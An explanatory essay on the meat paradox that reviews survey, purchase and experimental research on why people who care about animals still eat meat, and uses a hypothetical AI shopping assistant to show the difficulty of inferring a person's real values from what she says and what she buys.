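# The meat paradox and which human attitude toward animals counts as the real value

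## What the meat paradox is and why it matters which attitude is real

The meat paradox is that the same person can care about animals and eat meat whose production harms them. Helen, an invented but ordinary shopper in an English town, would tell a pollster or a friend without hesitating that animal suffering matters. Every week she buys a whole chicken from the supermarket's cheapest range and roasts it for her family. The chicken comes from a factory farm, which rears large numbers of animals intensively at low cost. Psychologists have spent some fifteen years asking how people like Helen can care about animals and still eat them. A further question is what someone acting on her behalf should conclude she wants.

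The name "meat paradox" goes back to a paper by three psychologists, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*. They started from the observation that people "enjoy eating meat but disapprove of harming animals", and tested whether eating beef leads people to grant a cow less moral standing and less of a mind. In *Resolving the meat-paradox*, Bastian and Loughnan (2017) describe an "apparent psychological conflict" between a taste for meat and a moral response to animal suffering. Helen can care about chickens and still buy one every week, so this is not a paradox in the logical sense.

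Other researchers use the term more broadly. In *A Structured Literature Review of the Meat Paradox*, Gradidge, Zawisza and colleagues (2021) apply it to any use of animals that harms them, including hunting and bullfighting, and treat the paradox as a form of psychological discomfort. Defining it as discomfort builds an explanation into the definition. The narrower definition requires only that a person cares about animals and eats them, so Helen fits it whether or not she has ever felt uneasy about eating meat.

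### How common the combination is

Almost everyone eats some meat. *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?* (Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman, 2026) reports that 5% of the 2,096 American adults in a January 2026 Harris Poll said they never eat meat, fish, seafood or poultry. Many of the other 95% eat some meals without meat. In Britain, 68% of adults call themselves meat eaters, 16% flexitarians (people who limit meat without giving it up), 6% vegetarians and 2% vegans, according to the RSPCA's *Animal Kindness Index 2026* (2026). The animal welfare charity runs this annual survey with its Scottish and Ulster counterparts, and YouGov polled 5,797 adults for it, according to the RSPCA's *Kindness Index 2026 key findings* (2026).

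However, in the same survey, 74% found farrowing crates (narrow pens for sows with newborn piglets) unacceptable, 70% objected to keeping chickens in cages, and 65% objected to breeding chickens for fast growth. Cages mainly affect laying hens, so the 65% figure is the most relevant to Helen's purchase. About 86% support protecting animal welfare by law. American answers look similar. Sentient Media, a news outlet that covers farming, cites a 2023 survey by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in which 79% of adults were somewhat or very concerned about what industrial-scale farms do to animal welfare, and 75% favored a ban on new ones.

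Of the 2,000 UK adults sampled for The Vegan Society's *Empathy Index* (2026), 82% eat meat and 65% find the factory farming of animals for food unacceptable. These figures show a paradox only if some of the same people both eat meat and object. Even if everyone who avoids meat objects, at least 47% of the sample (82 + 65 − 100) must do both. If meat eaters object as often as everyone else, the overlap is about 53%. So roughly half of British adults are in about the same position as Helen.

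Some of them might eat only meat from farms they approve of, but few can do so all the time because so much of the supply comes from intensive farms. The Vegan Society cites an estimate that 85% of farmed animals in the UK live on factory farms, and the RSPCA puts the share in intensive systems at over 70%. Both organizations campaign on behalf of animals, and the wording of a question can change the answer considerably, but only a very large error would eliminate the overlap.

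The gap does not seem to be closing. Between 2022 and 2026, the share of self-described meat eaters in the RSPCA survey rose by six percentage points, while the share who said they had cut down on animal products out of concern for welfare fell from 34% to 27%. But over the past year, the share of people who disagree that animal welfare is not a priority for them rose from 59% to 63%.

### Cognitive dissonance

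The usual psychological account of people like Helen begins with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's attitudes and conduct conflict, which people then try to reduce. The psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory in 1957, and two years later he and Merrill Carlsmith published a famous test of it. They had Stanford students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time, then paid some of them to tell another person that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, they asked the students to rate the tasks honestly. Students paid $1 for the lie rated the tasks more highly than students paid $20, who had a ready excuse for lying. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that the students paid $1, with hardly any excuse, had reduced the conflict by coming to believe that the tasks were quite enjoyable.

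Helen's belief that animals should not suffer would clash with her liking for roast chicken. Bastian and Loughnan think that eating chicken also threatens her picture of herself, because a good person does not harm the weak. She could get rid of the discomfort by giving up chicken or by ceasing to care about chickens. She could also keep eating chicken and caring about chickens, but lose sight of the connection between the two.

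Gradidge and colleagues argue by elimination that most people do the last of these, since most go on reporting concern and most go on eating meat. The argument works only if people felt discomfort to begin with, and there is little direct evidence that they did. Their review covered 73 studies of how people who eat or otherwise use animals deal with the conflict. Seventy of the studies fit the dissonance account. Only five measured the discomfort itself, though all five supported the theory. Three studies did not fit the account, and in one of them people held contradictory ideas about meat with no apparent unease. Gradidge and colleagues reply that such cases could also be dissonance reduction. That is possible, but it rests on interpreting the interviews rather than measuring discomfort.

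If people adjust their attitudes to suit their conduct, as the theory holds, then what Helen says about chickens on Monday may depend partly on what she ate on Sunday. Her words would then be a poor independent check on what her purchases suggest she values.

### What people say and what they buy

Economists distinguish two kinds of evidence about what a person wants. A stated preference is what someone says they want or value when asked. A revealed preference is what their choices would show they want if the choices were rational and informed.

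Anyone who goes by Helen's stated preferences has to decide which of her statements to follow and how she would rank them if they conflicted. She says that animal suffering matters, but over a year she might also say that there is nothing wrong with eating an animal that has had a decent life, that she ought to eat less meat, and that the government should shut down the worst farms. These statements do not exactly contradict one another, but they would lead to different purchases.

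Revealed preference has the advantage of relying on choices that Helen has to pay for. If a standard chicken costs £4, a free-range one on the next shelf costs £11, and she buys the standard one, an observer can infer that she would rather have that bird and £7 than the free-range bird. Leaving aside any difference in taste, a better life for one chicken was worth at most £7 to her that day, and possibly nothing. The purchase shows only that she did not care enough to pay £7 more, though people often misread it as proof that she does not care at all.

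Even this modest inference depends on the definition's condition that the choice was rational and informed. Helen may well know little about how the bird lived. The Vegan Society cites research by a group called Project Phoenix in which 96% of people in the UK either did not know how many animals are factory-farmed or underestimated the number. Helen may also have been tired, with two children in tow, and reached for the packet she always buys.

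Asking people about their purchases does not get around the problem, because their answers are still statements rather than sales records. In the RSPCA survey, around 70% of adults say that they always or sometimes buy higher-welfare meat, eggs or dairy products, but only 20% reported buying higher-welfare products when asked what they had done to help animals in the past twelve months. The RSPCA sees a disconnect between intention and behavior. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. A person who buys free-range eggs for the flavor could truthfully say yes to the first and leave the second blank, and "sometimes" can mean twice a year.

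### What a value learner would have to decide

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from data such as their choices and statements, so that its designers do not have to specify those values in advance. Suppose Helen asks such an assistant to do her weekly shopping. It has to choose what to buy based on three years of her receipts and a conversation from last spring in which she told it, after watching a documentary, that she hates what happens to chickens.

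If the assistant goes by Helen's receipts, it orders the £4 chicken, and she will probably not complain. If it goes by the conversation, it orders the £11 bird or none at all, and she may feel that software is spending her money to lecture her. It could also go by what she would choose if she knew more about the farm or had longer to think, or by which of her conflicting wishes she would want to win. Each of these is harder to observe than a receipt and makes it easier for the designers to attribute their own values to Helen. Training the system on purchases alone still decides the question, in favor of the £4 chicken, without anyone having to give a reason.

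Either mistake does harm. An assistant that wrongly treats Helen's concern as her real value spends her money on something she does not much want and overrides her in her own kitchen. An assistant that wrongly treats her purchases as her real value continues a practice she would disown, in her name and now without her even having to pick up the packet. One household makes little difference to the number of animals on farms, but a default setting across millions of households might. The RSPCA estimates that a 3% annual fall in the consumption of animal products would mean around one billion fewer animals suffering on farms by 2050. Widely used shopping software could plausibly raise or lower consumption by a similar amount.

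Explanations of the gap differ over which attitude is the real one. If spending is better evidence of people's values than what they say about animals, Helen really wants the taste of chicken at a low price. If she is reducing dissonance, by keeping the animal out of mind or playing down how much it can feel, then her concern for animals is real and she is at ease eating meat because she suppresses that concern. She may instead be consistent, because she approves of humane use, the killing of well-treated animals for food, which is one of the answers offered in a Gallup question on animal rights. If her will is weak, her real attitude is her wish to eat less meat, and she fails to act on it every Saturday. If she believes that one chicken more or less changes nothing, she may really support a rule that binds everybody, which she can't express through her own shopping. Habit and social convention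 complicate all these accounts, since an observer can learn little about what people value from purchases they make out of routine or to please their families.

An assistant would act differently on each account. It might order the usual bird, leave chicken off the list, pay extra for free-range, or suggest a smaller order and hold Helen to it. On the last account, it might buy the usual bird and tell her about a public consultation on cages. Her receipts so far fit all five accounts. Three more years of receipts would not show which is right, because the same choices fit many combinations of what a person wants and how well they pursue it, as a formal result on inference from behavior shows.

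## How well surveys capture what people eat and what they value

Pollsters who report how many people both care about animals and eat them rely on self-reports for attitudes and diet alike. What people eat is easier to check than what they value, because a researcher can ask someone whether she is a vegetarian and then ask, item by item, what she ate yesterday.

### Vegetarians who report eating meat

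In a 24-hour dietary recall, an interviewer asks a person item by item what they ate the previous day. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government study of a nationally representative sample, includes two recalls per participant. From 2007 to 2010, interviewers also asked, "Do you consider yourself to be a vegetarian?" Storz, Huber and Koeder (2026), in *A US‐Based Epidemiological Analysis Reveals Large Discordance*, compared the answers of 15,489 people. About 2.2% called themselves vegetarian, but only 1.1% both called themselves vegetarian and reported no meat or fish on either day. So about half of the self-described vegetarians reported eating meat or fish on at least one of the two days.

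Juan, Yamini and Britten found much the same in 2015. Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, says in its summary *I Think, Therefore I Am?* that 48% of the self-identified vegetarians in their data reported eating meat, poultry or seafood, and 27% reported some red meat. The 2015 study used the same national survey, so it checks the arithmetic but doesn't add evidence from a second population. A federal food survey from the 1990s is consistent with this. Haddad and Tanzman (2003), in *What do vegetarians in the United States eat?*, used two recalls from each of 13,313 people aged six and over, and ignored anything under 10 grams of meat a day, about a mouthful. Self-defined vegetarians with no meat in their recalls made up 0.9% of the sample.

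The best British numbers come from UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers. About 211,000 of them filled in a questionnaire about the previous day's food at least once between 2009 and 2012, and some did so five times. Francis, Westerman and colleagues (2024) had trouble finding a group of strict vegetarians for their genetic study, *Gene-vegetarianism interactions in calcium, estimated glomerular filtration rate, and testosterone*. In each round, between 10% and 14% of the people who said they routinely followed a vegetarian or vegan diet also reported on the same form that they had eaten meat or fish the day before.

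Answers to a question about longer-term habits showed far more meat-eating. Of those who called themselves vegetarian on their first questionnaire, about 44% had said on joining the study that they ate meat or fish at least sometimes. Some may have stopped before filling in that questionnaire. People were also inconsistent in calling themselves vegetarian. Among those who did so at least once and filled in two questionnaires, 65% did so both times, and among those who filled in all five, only 45% did so every time. Of the 9,115 people who had ever called themselves vegetarian or vegan, 3,205 met the criteria of Francis and colleagues. Another 1,136 failed only because they had made a major change to their diet in the past five years, which for some was presumably giving up meat.

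The British one-day figure is much lower than the American 50%, partly because the American figure covers two days. The British volunteers also answered both questions on one form, where a contradiction is easy to notice. The American researchers worked from lists of everything people had eaten, and counted soups and gravies containing meat.

### Why the label and the diet differ

The NHANES interviewers did not define "vegetarian", and many people think it allows fish or chicken. People also differ on what counts as "meat". In one American poll, 8% of adults said they never eat meat, but the Vegetarian Resource Group, which promotes vegetarian diets, classified only about 3% as vegetarian after asking about particular foods. Loose definitions cannot fully explain why some self-described vegetarians eat meat, though, because more than half of those who did in the data used by Juan, Yamini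 and Britten had eaten red meat, which hardly anybody considers vegetarian.

The label "vegetarian" may also describe what a person is trying to do. In *The Netherlands Cohort Study*, half of the self-reported vegetarians reported some meat on a questionnaire about how often they ate various foods, but only about as much as people who eat meat one day a week. Haddad and Tanzman found that adults who called themselves vegetarian had a lower body mass index than ordinary meat eaters, whether or not meat appeared in their dietary recalls. So even self-described vegetarians who eat some meat eat differently from ordinary meat eaters. If they are trying to be vegetarian and sometimes failing, that would explain this pattern and fit with how many vegetarians go back to meat. But a habit of not counting occasional exceptions, such as turkey at Christmas, would also explain the pattern, and the food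 data cannot distinguish between the two.

Recalls are also flawed because they cover only one or two days. On the first recall day in NHANES, 14.3% of people reported no meat or fish, more than six times the share who called themselves vegetarian. That result could have occurred even if hardly any of them were vegetarian. If every American ate meat on six days out of seven, one person in seven, or 14.3%, would report none in a one-day recall. With two recall days the share fell to 4%, and most of those people did not consider themselves vegetarian either. Storz and colleagues conclude that recalls alone exaggerate the number of vegetarians and recommend combining them with the question about whether people consider themselves vegetarian.

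Misreporting also distorts estimates of vegetarianism, because meat eaters are so numerous that even a low error rate among them produces many false vegetarians. Suppose a pollster questions 2,000 adults, of whom 40 (2%) never eat meat and report this correctly. If 3% of the 1,960 meat eaters also say they never eat meat, because they misread the question, clicked carelessly or described a diet they plan to start, that adds about 59 false vegetarians. The poll would then find that 5% of adults never eat meat, although about six in ten of the people in that group do.

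Mistakes by the real vegetarians matter much less. If half of them wrongly said that they ate meat, the total would fall by only 20. In general, if *v* is the true share of vegetarians, *m* the share of vegetarians who fail to say so, and *e* the share of meat eaters who wrongly claim to be vegetarian, then

reported share = *v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*e*.

When *v* is small, the second term is almost equal to *e*, whatever the exact number of vegetarians. In NHANES, people who called themselves vegetarian but reported eating meat made up only 1.1% of the whole sample, yet they equaled the confirmed vegetarians in number.

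The 5% who said they never eat meat in the Harris Poll could therefore be mostly real cases or mostly survey error. This is a serious problem for anyone who studies vegetarians or wants to know whether their numbers are growing. It hardly affects the meat paradox, since 95% of people would eat meat in the first case and perhaps 98% in the second.

Purchase records avoid misreporting but are incomplete. In a chapter of *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, Woolley (2026) and two coauthors tracked the groceries of 40,000 to 60,000 American households. The share that bought no meat in a given month rose from 5.0% in 2005 to 6.2% at the end of 2019, and the share that bought no animal products rose from 0.5% to 1.3%. But the records leave out restaurant meals and fresh food without a standard barcode, so a household that gets its meat only from restaurants and a butcher's counter would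 count as meat-free.

Suppose Helen's brother tells his shopping assistant that he is a vegetarian, but his receipts show a packet of bacon every month or so. The receipts are the better guide to what he will eat next month, while what he says is better evidence of what he would like to eat. The assistant would be wrong to discard his statement as false, or to start adding bacon to the order every week.

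### Whether people care as much as they say

Researchers have no equivalent of a dietary recall for measuring how much someone cares about chickens. The obvious worry about asking people is social desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the systematic gap between a person's true attitude and the answer they give when they expect someone to judge it against a social norm. People may shade their answers because they fear material consequences, want others to think well of them, or want to think well of themselves. Helen risks nothing by telling a pollster that chickens don't matter, and nobody will think less of her for saying so on an anonymous web form, but she may still avoid that answer because she wants to think well of herself.

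The size of the bias varies widely among topics where researchers can check answers against records. In a Norwegian local election, 4.2% of people interviewed by phone overreported voting, compared with 2.8% of people who answered online, and hardly anyone underreported it. In a study of Ugandan firms, 85% of tax evaders denied evading tax. We can't work out from first principles where concern for farm animals falls in this range, and there are no official records to check people's answers against.

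In *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning* (2009), the agricultural economists Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood tried to avoid this problem by asking US households about the average American's views as well as their own. Only 15.6% said low meat prices were more important than the well-being of farm animals, but 67.5% said the average American thinks so. People have no reason to flatter the average American, and if they guess at other people's views partly by consulting their own, their answers about the average American are more candid than their answers about themselves. Lusk and Norwood conclude that people care much less about farm animals than they say.

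The 67.5% figure is not an estimate of how many people put low prices first. If 55% of Americans did, every well-informed respondent could truthfully say that the average American does, and the survey would show 100%. Respondents may also have based their answers on what they see other people buy, in which case the answers can't be used as an independent check on what purchases suggest. Or they may have a low opinion of their neighbors. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that people can be systematically wrong about what others think, and they found little evidence on how well such questions work. They describe a more careful version, in which researchers ask some respondents what other people would say and other respondents what those people truly believe. A large difference would suggest that respondents think people misrepresent their views. In the studies they cite, which covered other topics,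 the difference was small.

Lusk and Norwood (2009) applied the same idea to money in *An Inferred Valuation Method*, which argues that people get some satisfaction from merely saying they would pay for a good cause. Suppose Helen says she would pay £5 extra for a free-range chicken and predicts that other shoppers would pay £2. She gets no such satisfaction from the prediction. If £2 is also a fair guess at her own valuation, the other £3 reflects the satisfaction of sounding generous. The method depends on this assumption, but Helen may really care more than other shoppers do.

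*Bridging the gap between laboratory experiments and naturally occurring markets* (2009) compared laboratory behavior with behavior in the field and found that people in the laboratory overstated their preferences for familiar goods with a moral side. In some cases, the amount people said they would pay was more than twice the inferred value, though that ratio is not specific to animal welfare. *Consumer Willingness to Pay for Livestock Credence Attribute Claim Verification* (Olynk, Tonsor and Wolf, 2010) compared direct and indirect questions about claims for how farmers had produced milk and pork chops, and also found statistically significant social desirability bias. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that people overstate what they would pay, but halving the stated amount is at best a rough correction.

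A list experiment estimates support for a view without asking people to reveal their own or guess what others think. Researchers show one group three innocuous statements and ask how many, but not which, each person agrees with. A second group gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support a ban on cages for hens". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the researchers infer that 60% support the ban. Lai, Boaitey and Minegishi compared this technique with direct questions about farm animal welfare measures in *Behind the veil* (2022) and found that the direct questions consistently gave higher support.

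This could mean that people had exaggerated their support, or that some of them did not bother to count. Someone who answers "two" whichever list they see adds nothing to the difference between the groups, so they lower the estimate just as a real opponent of the ban would. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against the truth for each individual, and the lists were less accurate than direct questions in both. A list also doesn't remove bias from self-image, since Helen still knows which statements she counted.

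Spending real money is a harder test of people's concern for animals than answering a survey. In their review *Animal Welfare Economics* (2011), Lusk and Norwood cite a mail survey in which 591 British households said they would hypothetically accept egg prices 30% higher, on average, to phase out cages. In their own experiment, participants bid real money to move 1,000 sows and all their offspring from a system of gestation crates (narrow stalls for pregnant pigs) to pasture. The participants were not buying pork, so taste did not affect their bids, and a winning bid would change the lives of a large number of animals. The median bid was $1, or a tenth of a cent per sow, though a small minority bid very large amounts.

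A sum as small as a dollar is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people would make large sacrifices for pigs if they had an effective way to do so, though some participants may have thought that farmers or the government should pay. Ignorance probably biases many ordinary survey answers in the opposite direction from politeness, because most American consumers believe that far more animals live in free-range systems than do. Lusk and Norwood report that most people, once they learn about cages and crates, say they would pay more than the extra cost of the alternatives, although they may be overstating this.

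These experiments don't show that the concern is fake. Even if two thirds of Americans rank low prices above the well-being of farm animals, they may still care, as Helen may when she buys the £4 bird. Someone who exaggerates her concern presumably thinks a decent person would feel it, which is itself a fact about her values. Stated concern is much weaker evidence of how much someone would give up. If Helen says she hates what happens to chickens, her assistant has good reason to offer her the £11 bird, but little reason to assume she would pay for it every week.

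## How meat eaters avoid the conflict or justify it

If Helen cares about chickens even a little, she needs some way to keep that concern from spoiling Sunday lunch. The psychologist Hank Rothgerber divides the ways people manage this conflict into indirect and direct strategies, a scheme Gradidge and colleagues used in their review of 73 studies. An indirect strategy keeps the conflict from coming to mind, as when Helen avoids a second documentary about poultry sheds. A direct strategy justifies the meal once the conflict has come to mind, as when she tells herself that children need meat to grow.

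A meat eater's purchase means different things depending on whether she avoids the conflict or justifies it. If chickens never cross her mind in the supermarket, she hasn't put a cheap roast ahead of her concern for them, because she never weighed the two. If she thinks of the chicken and buys it anyway because she believes her children need the meat, she has put their needs ahead of that concern, though perhaps because of a mistaken belief about nutrition.

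### What sets off the discomfort

Only 32 of the 73 studies looked at triggers. The most common, used in eight studies, was a reminder that meat comes from an animal, such as a photograph of a pig or the word "pig" in place of "pork". In four studies researchers reminded people of animal suffering, and in another four they reminded people of their own meat eating, sometimes along with the harm it does.

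Other triggers are less obvious. Just reading a short description of a vegetarian can make meat eaters uneasy, according to *Disentangling the meat paradox* (Buttlar and Pauer, 2026), presumably because it reminds them that they have chosen differently. In seven of the studies that Gradidge and colleagues reviewed, people distanced themselves more from an animal when researchers described it as edible.

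These counts mostly reflect what researchers chose to test. Gradidge and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies that compare triggers to find out which cause the most discomfort. Laboratory studies also can't show how often the conflict arises in everyday life. Buttlar and Pauer cite newer studies in which meat eaters answered questions repeatedly during their ordinary days and reported regular episodes of dissonance. Earlier researchers had assumed that people avoid the conflict so well that they rarely feel it.

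### Conflict before and after the choice

Buttlar and Pauer distinguish two states that much of the literature treats as one. Ambivalence is a conflict within an attitude, and dissonance is a conflict between an attitude and a commitment. If Helen likes roast chicken but dislikes what happened to the chicken on the supermarket shelf, she is ambivalent as she stands there. Once the chicken is in her oven, she has committed herself, and she feels dissonance because her dislike conflicts with that commitment.

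Psychologists also distinguish potential ambivalence, which means having strong evaluations on both sides, from felt ambivalence, the unpleasant awareness of being torn. A common way to calculate potential ambivalence is to ask people how positive they find something, ignoring its bad side, and how negative they find it, ignoring its good side. If *P* and *N* are the two answers on a scale from 0 to 100, then

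potential ambivalence = (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|.

The first term is large when the evaluations are strong, and the second subtracts points when one of them dominates. If Helen rates chicken 80 for its good side and 70 for its bad side, she scores 75 − 10 = 65. If she rates the bad side only 10, she scores 45 − 70 = −25. Someone can have a high score without feeling ambivalent. *Meating Conflict* reports that measures of potential and felt ambivalence often correlate only moderately, because people can hold opposing evaluations without thinking about both until a situation such as grocery shopping brings them to mind.

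Potential ambivalence about meat, which means having some evaluations that go against one's overall view of it, is very common, at least in Germany. Buttlar and Pauer cite a sample of German students in which 94.3% of meat eaters and 70.8% of vegetarians and vegans gave at least one such evaluation. In a representative sample of the German public, 66.8% of meat eaters said they felt conflicted about eating meat. Some were no doubt thinking of their health or the climate, but when researchers asked meat eaters an open question about their reasons, they mentioned animal ethics most often.

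That leaves about a third who did not report feeling conflicted. They may not care about animals, may see nothing wrong with killing them for food, or may successfully avoid thinking about it. A survey of feelings can't distinguish between these explanations.

Buttlar and Pauer think that people respond to the conflict differently before and after they choose what to eat. Before the choice, when all the options are still open, meat eaters who feel more ambivalent tend to be more willing to go without meat. Meat eaters also looked for information on how to avoid meat when researchers reminded them of their ambivalence. After the choice, people have a reason to defend what they did, and they tend to deny responsibility, play down the animal's mind or justify their choice. This suggests that an assistant trying to find out what Helen thinks of cheap chicken should ask her before she orders it.

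### Keeping the animal out of mind

Dissociation means thinking of meat without thinking of the animal it came from. Kunst and Hohle ran the early experiments on it, publishing five studies in 2016 as *Meat eaters by dissociation*. Buttlar, Hahn and Chambon (2025) describe these studies in *A Matter of Preparation*. In the first, participants saw a whole chicken, chicken legs or fillets, or minced chicken. They associated the minced chicken least with an animal, and this went with less empathy for the bird. In the second, people saw a whole roast pig with or without its head. Without the head, they felt less empathy and less disgust, and they were more willing to eat the pig and less interested in a vegetarian dish. In the later studies, showing a live animal next to a meat advertisement, or using the word "cow" instead of "beef", had the opposite effect.

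Buttlar and colleagues noticed that these experiments varied how much of the animal was visible but left out cooking, which also disguises blood. They analyzed the answers of 1,189 American meat eaters, each of whom had rated one picture of meat that was either whole or cut up and either raw or cooked. They expected both kinds of preparation to reduce conflict and disgust. Cutting the meat up did reduce compassion, but cooking, not cutting, made people feel less conflicted, less disgusted and more eager to eat the dish. Some of that must reflect an ordinary reluctance to eat raw meat, since the researchers asked whether people would like to eat the food right now.

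Meat eaters can dissociate meat from animals actively, by pushing the thought of the animal away, or passively, by never having it. Benningstad, Rothgerber and Kunst (2024), in *Development of the Passive and Active Meat-Animal Dissociation Scale (MADS)*, wrote a questionnaire to separate the two. It measures passive dissociation by agreement with statements like "Animals rarely come to mind when I eat meat" and active dissociation by agreement with statements like "I actively avoid meat that visibly reminds me of an animal". Among 300 American meat eaters, passive scores were unrelated to active scores.

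People who scored high on passive dissociation ate more red meat and poultry, felt less empathy and were less interested in cutting down for the animals' sake. Those who scored high on active dissociation had more empathy, were more easily disgusted, ate slightly more vegetarian meals and more often wanted to eat less meat out of concern for animals. Active dissociation is therefore fairly good evidence of concern, since people don't need to suppress a thought that doesn't bother them. Passive dissociation is harder to interpret. It could hide a concern that would appear if something prompted it, or there could be very little concern to hide. The correlations with empathy somewhat favor the second explanation.

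Benningstad and colleagues then repeated the pig's head experiment with 628 Americans. As before, seeing the head made people less willing to eat the roast, by about half a standard deviation, and more willing to consider a vegetarian alternative. But it had no detectable effect on either kind of dissociation, which was supposed to explain why the head puts people off. People may simply find the head disgusting. Or, as Benningstad and colleagues suggest, the questionnaire may measure a lasting habit, so that one photograph wouldn't change whether animals "rarely come to mind".

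In a third study, 231 people who worked in the American and British meat industries dissociated meat from animals about as much as ordinary consumers did, despite their familiarity with carcasses. Those who suppressed the thought of the animal reported more stress at work and were more likely to want to leave their jobs. So suppressing the thought does not seem to get rid of the discomfort, although stress might also make people suppress more.

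Helen's supermarket makes it much easier for her to dissociate meat from animals by selling chicken without head, feet or feathers. Gradidge and colleagues cite research in which Americans dissociated more than Ecuadorians, who often see meat served with the animal's head attached. They also describe a study of families who raised animals at home and ate them. Children often refused to eat meat when they first learned where it came from. With some influence from their parents, many went back to it, and some settled on eating only shop-bought meat, which came from animals they had never met.

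Strategic ignorance involves avoiding information rather than associations. A strategically ignorant shopper suspects that the facts about farms are unpleasant and takes care not to learn them. Other people simply don't know how most chickens live, and it is very hard for an observer to tell the two kinds of ignorance apart. One study of "Meatless Monday" in the Norwegian armed forces concluded that people were unaware of meat's harmful effects on health and the environment. Gradidge and colleagues reply that this ignorance could have been strategic, and that strategically ignorant people do experience dissonance, but their ignorance makes it undetectable.

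If meat eaters' discomfort can be undetectable, the theory is too easy to defend, because any result is compatible with it. A better test would offer people a two-minute description of how broiler chickens live. Someone who merely doesn't know has no particular reason to decline, while someone who is avoiding the subject does. People might also decline because they are busy, so the researchers would need to offer them an equally long and dull description of something unrelated, such as potatoes.

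### Showing people the animal when they choose

If dissociation keeps people eating meat, then reminding them of the animal should reduce how much meat they choose. Schiller, Ruby and Sproesser (2024) preregistered an experiment in Austria to test this, recording the design and planned analysis in advance, and published the results in the journal *Appetite* the following year. Their plan called for 1,600 meat eaters, representative of the Austrian population, to shop in a simulated online supermarket. One group saw meat with no animal label. The other three groups saw neutral, positive or negative pictures of chickens, pigs and cattle next to the meat, and the negative ones showed animals in poor conditions. Afterward, participants answered questions about what they had thought and felt.

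Compared with no label, the negative pictures caused the largest drop in how much meat people chose. They seem to have worked by making people think of the animal and feel empathy, disgust and guilt.

The neutral pictures of pigs had little effect, even though they break the dissociation between pork and pigs as well as pictures of pigs in filthy pens do. The negative pictures also showed shoppers something about how the animal had lived. Many shoppers may have been able to accept that bacon was once a pig but not that the pig had been miserable, which would fit an objection to cruelty rather than to killing.

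The positive pictures appear to have made eating meat seem more acceptable, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Onwezen (2026) argues that ordinary welfare labels carry a similar risk. Most labels are positive, with higher scores for better treatment, and she thinks this can lead people who care about animals to make choices that go against their values, and can make current levels of meat eating look normal.

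Shoppers may already treat unlabelled meat as if it came from a humane farm. Anderson and Barrett (2016), in *Affective Beliefs Influence the Experience of Eating Meat*, gave people meat to taste, in some cases with a description of the farm. Participants who read that it came from a factory farm found it less pleasant, saltier and greasier, and they ate less of it. Those who read nothing about the farm reacted much like those who read that it was humane. Helen may therefore enjoy her £4 chicken partly because she pictures a decent farm, or at least doesn't picture a bad one.

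People in a simulated shop don't have to pay for or eat what they choose. *Seeing Animals, Choosing Plants*, by Murray, Meleady and Hodson, used real sales from a British university cafeteria in April and May 2025. It compared sales under the usual menus with sales when the same menus showed a plain photograph of the living animal next to each meat dish. The vegetarian share of 3,674 main meals rose from 15.2% to 17.9%, equivalent to about one diner in 37 switching. The odds of choosing a vegetarian meal were 22% higher with the photographs (95% confidence interval 2% to 45%).

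The lower end of that interval is close to no effect, and the study had no comparison cafeteria without the photographs. A warm week or an exam timetable could change sales by a couple of points. Still, the small increase is consistent with the limited effect of neutral pictures in the Austrian experiment.

Even when the menu showed the animals, 82% of the main meals the cafeteria sold contained meat or fish. Dissociation at the moment of choice therefore can't be the main reason most of these diners kept buying meat or fish. They might have had other defenses ready or not needed any.

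### The 4Ns

People who defend eating meat tend to give the same few reasons. The psychologist Melanie Joy listed three, that meat is natural, normal and necessary. In 2015 Piazza and colleagues asked people in several samples why they thought it was okay to eat meat, sorted the answers, and added a fourth reason, that meat is nice. Sayat and Bozo (2025), in *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye*, report that these four reasons, known as the 4Ns, covered 83% to 91% of the answers, depending on the sample.

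"Natural" covers claims that humans evolved to eat meat or that God made them that way. "Necessary" refers to health and strength, "normal" to what society accepts, and "nice" mostly to taste, which also drives what people buy even when they don't need a justification. Because the question asked people why eating meat is okay, their answers included only direct strategies and not avoidance, such as trying not to think about it.

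Piazza and colleagues turned the answers into a questionnaire with 16 statements, four for each N, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Examples are "A healthy diet requires at least some meat" and "Meals without meat would just be bland and boring". The full scale is consistent, and people who took it twice gave very similar answers (a correlation of 0.93). The "normal" part was weak. Participants took two of its statements, "Not eating meat is socially unacceptable" and "Most people I know eat meat", as questions of fact, and a vegan could agree with the second without approving of eating meat.

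Sayat and Bozo adapted the scale into Turkish with 520 participants, mostly students and people who answered posts on social media. They rewrote the two weak statements so that agreeing meant approving, for example "It is normal that meat-eating is socially acceptable". The answers then separated into four groups that matched the 4Ns, whereas Piazza and colleagues had ended up treating all 16 statements as one factor. The scale has no statement about religion, though, which could matter in a mainly Muslim country where animal sacrifice is part of a major holiday. An older questionnaire by Rothgerber includes such statements, like "God intended for us to eat animals".

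People who endorse the 4Ns more strongly tend to eat more meat, see animals as having less of a mind and think humans rank above other species. They score higher on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to stand above others, and are more often men. Women more often rely on indirect strategies such as avoidance. In Türkiye, Sayat and Bozo found that endorsing the 4Ns was similarly linked to meat eating, social dominance, belief in human superiority and masculinity.

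The correlation between the 4Ns and commitment to eating meat was very high, at 0.85, but it is less informative than it looks because commitment means agreeing with statements such as "I would never give up eating meat", and anyone who finds meals without meat bland and boring will probably agree. The correlation also does not show whether the justifications keep people eating meat or whether people who intend to keep eating it adopt the justifications.

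Joy argues more broadly that these reasons belong to an ideology she calls carnism. On this view, Helen grew up with the idea that eating chickens is natural and eating dogs is not, rather than working it out for herself. It came from a set of beliefs so widespread that people hardly recognize it as one. Researchers have since built a questionnaire to measure carnism, and Gradidge and colleagues describe its two parts. The first, carnistic defense, means justifying meat while viewing animals positively. The second, carnistic domination, is the belief that humans should dominate animals. Someone who holds only the belief in domination may have no conflict to resolve, so the meat paradox mainly involves carnistic defense.

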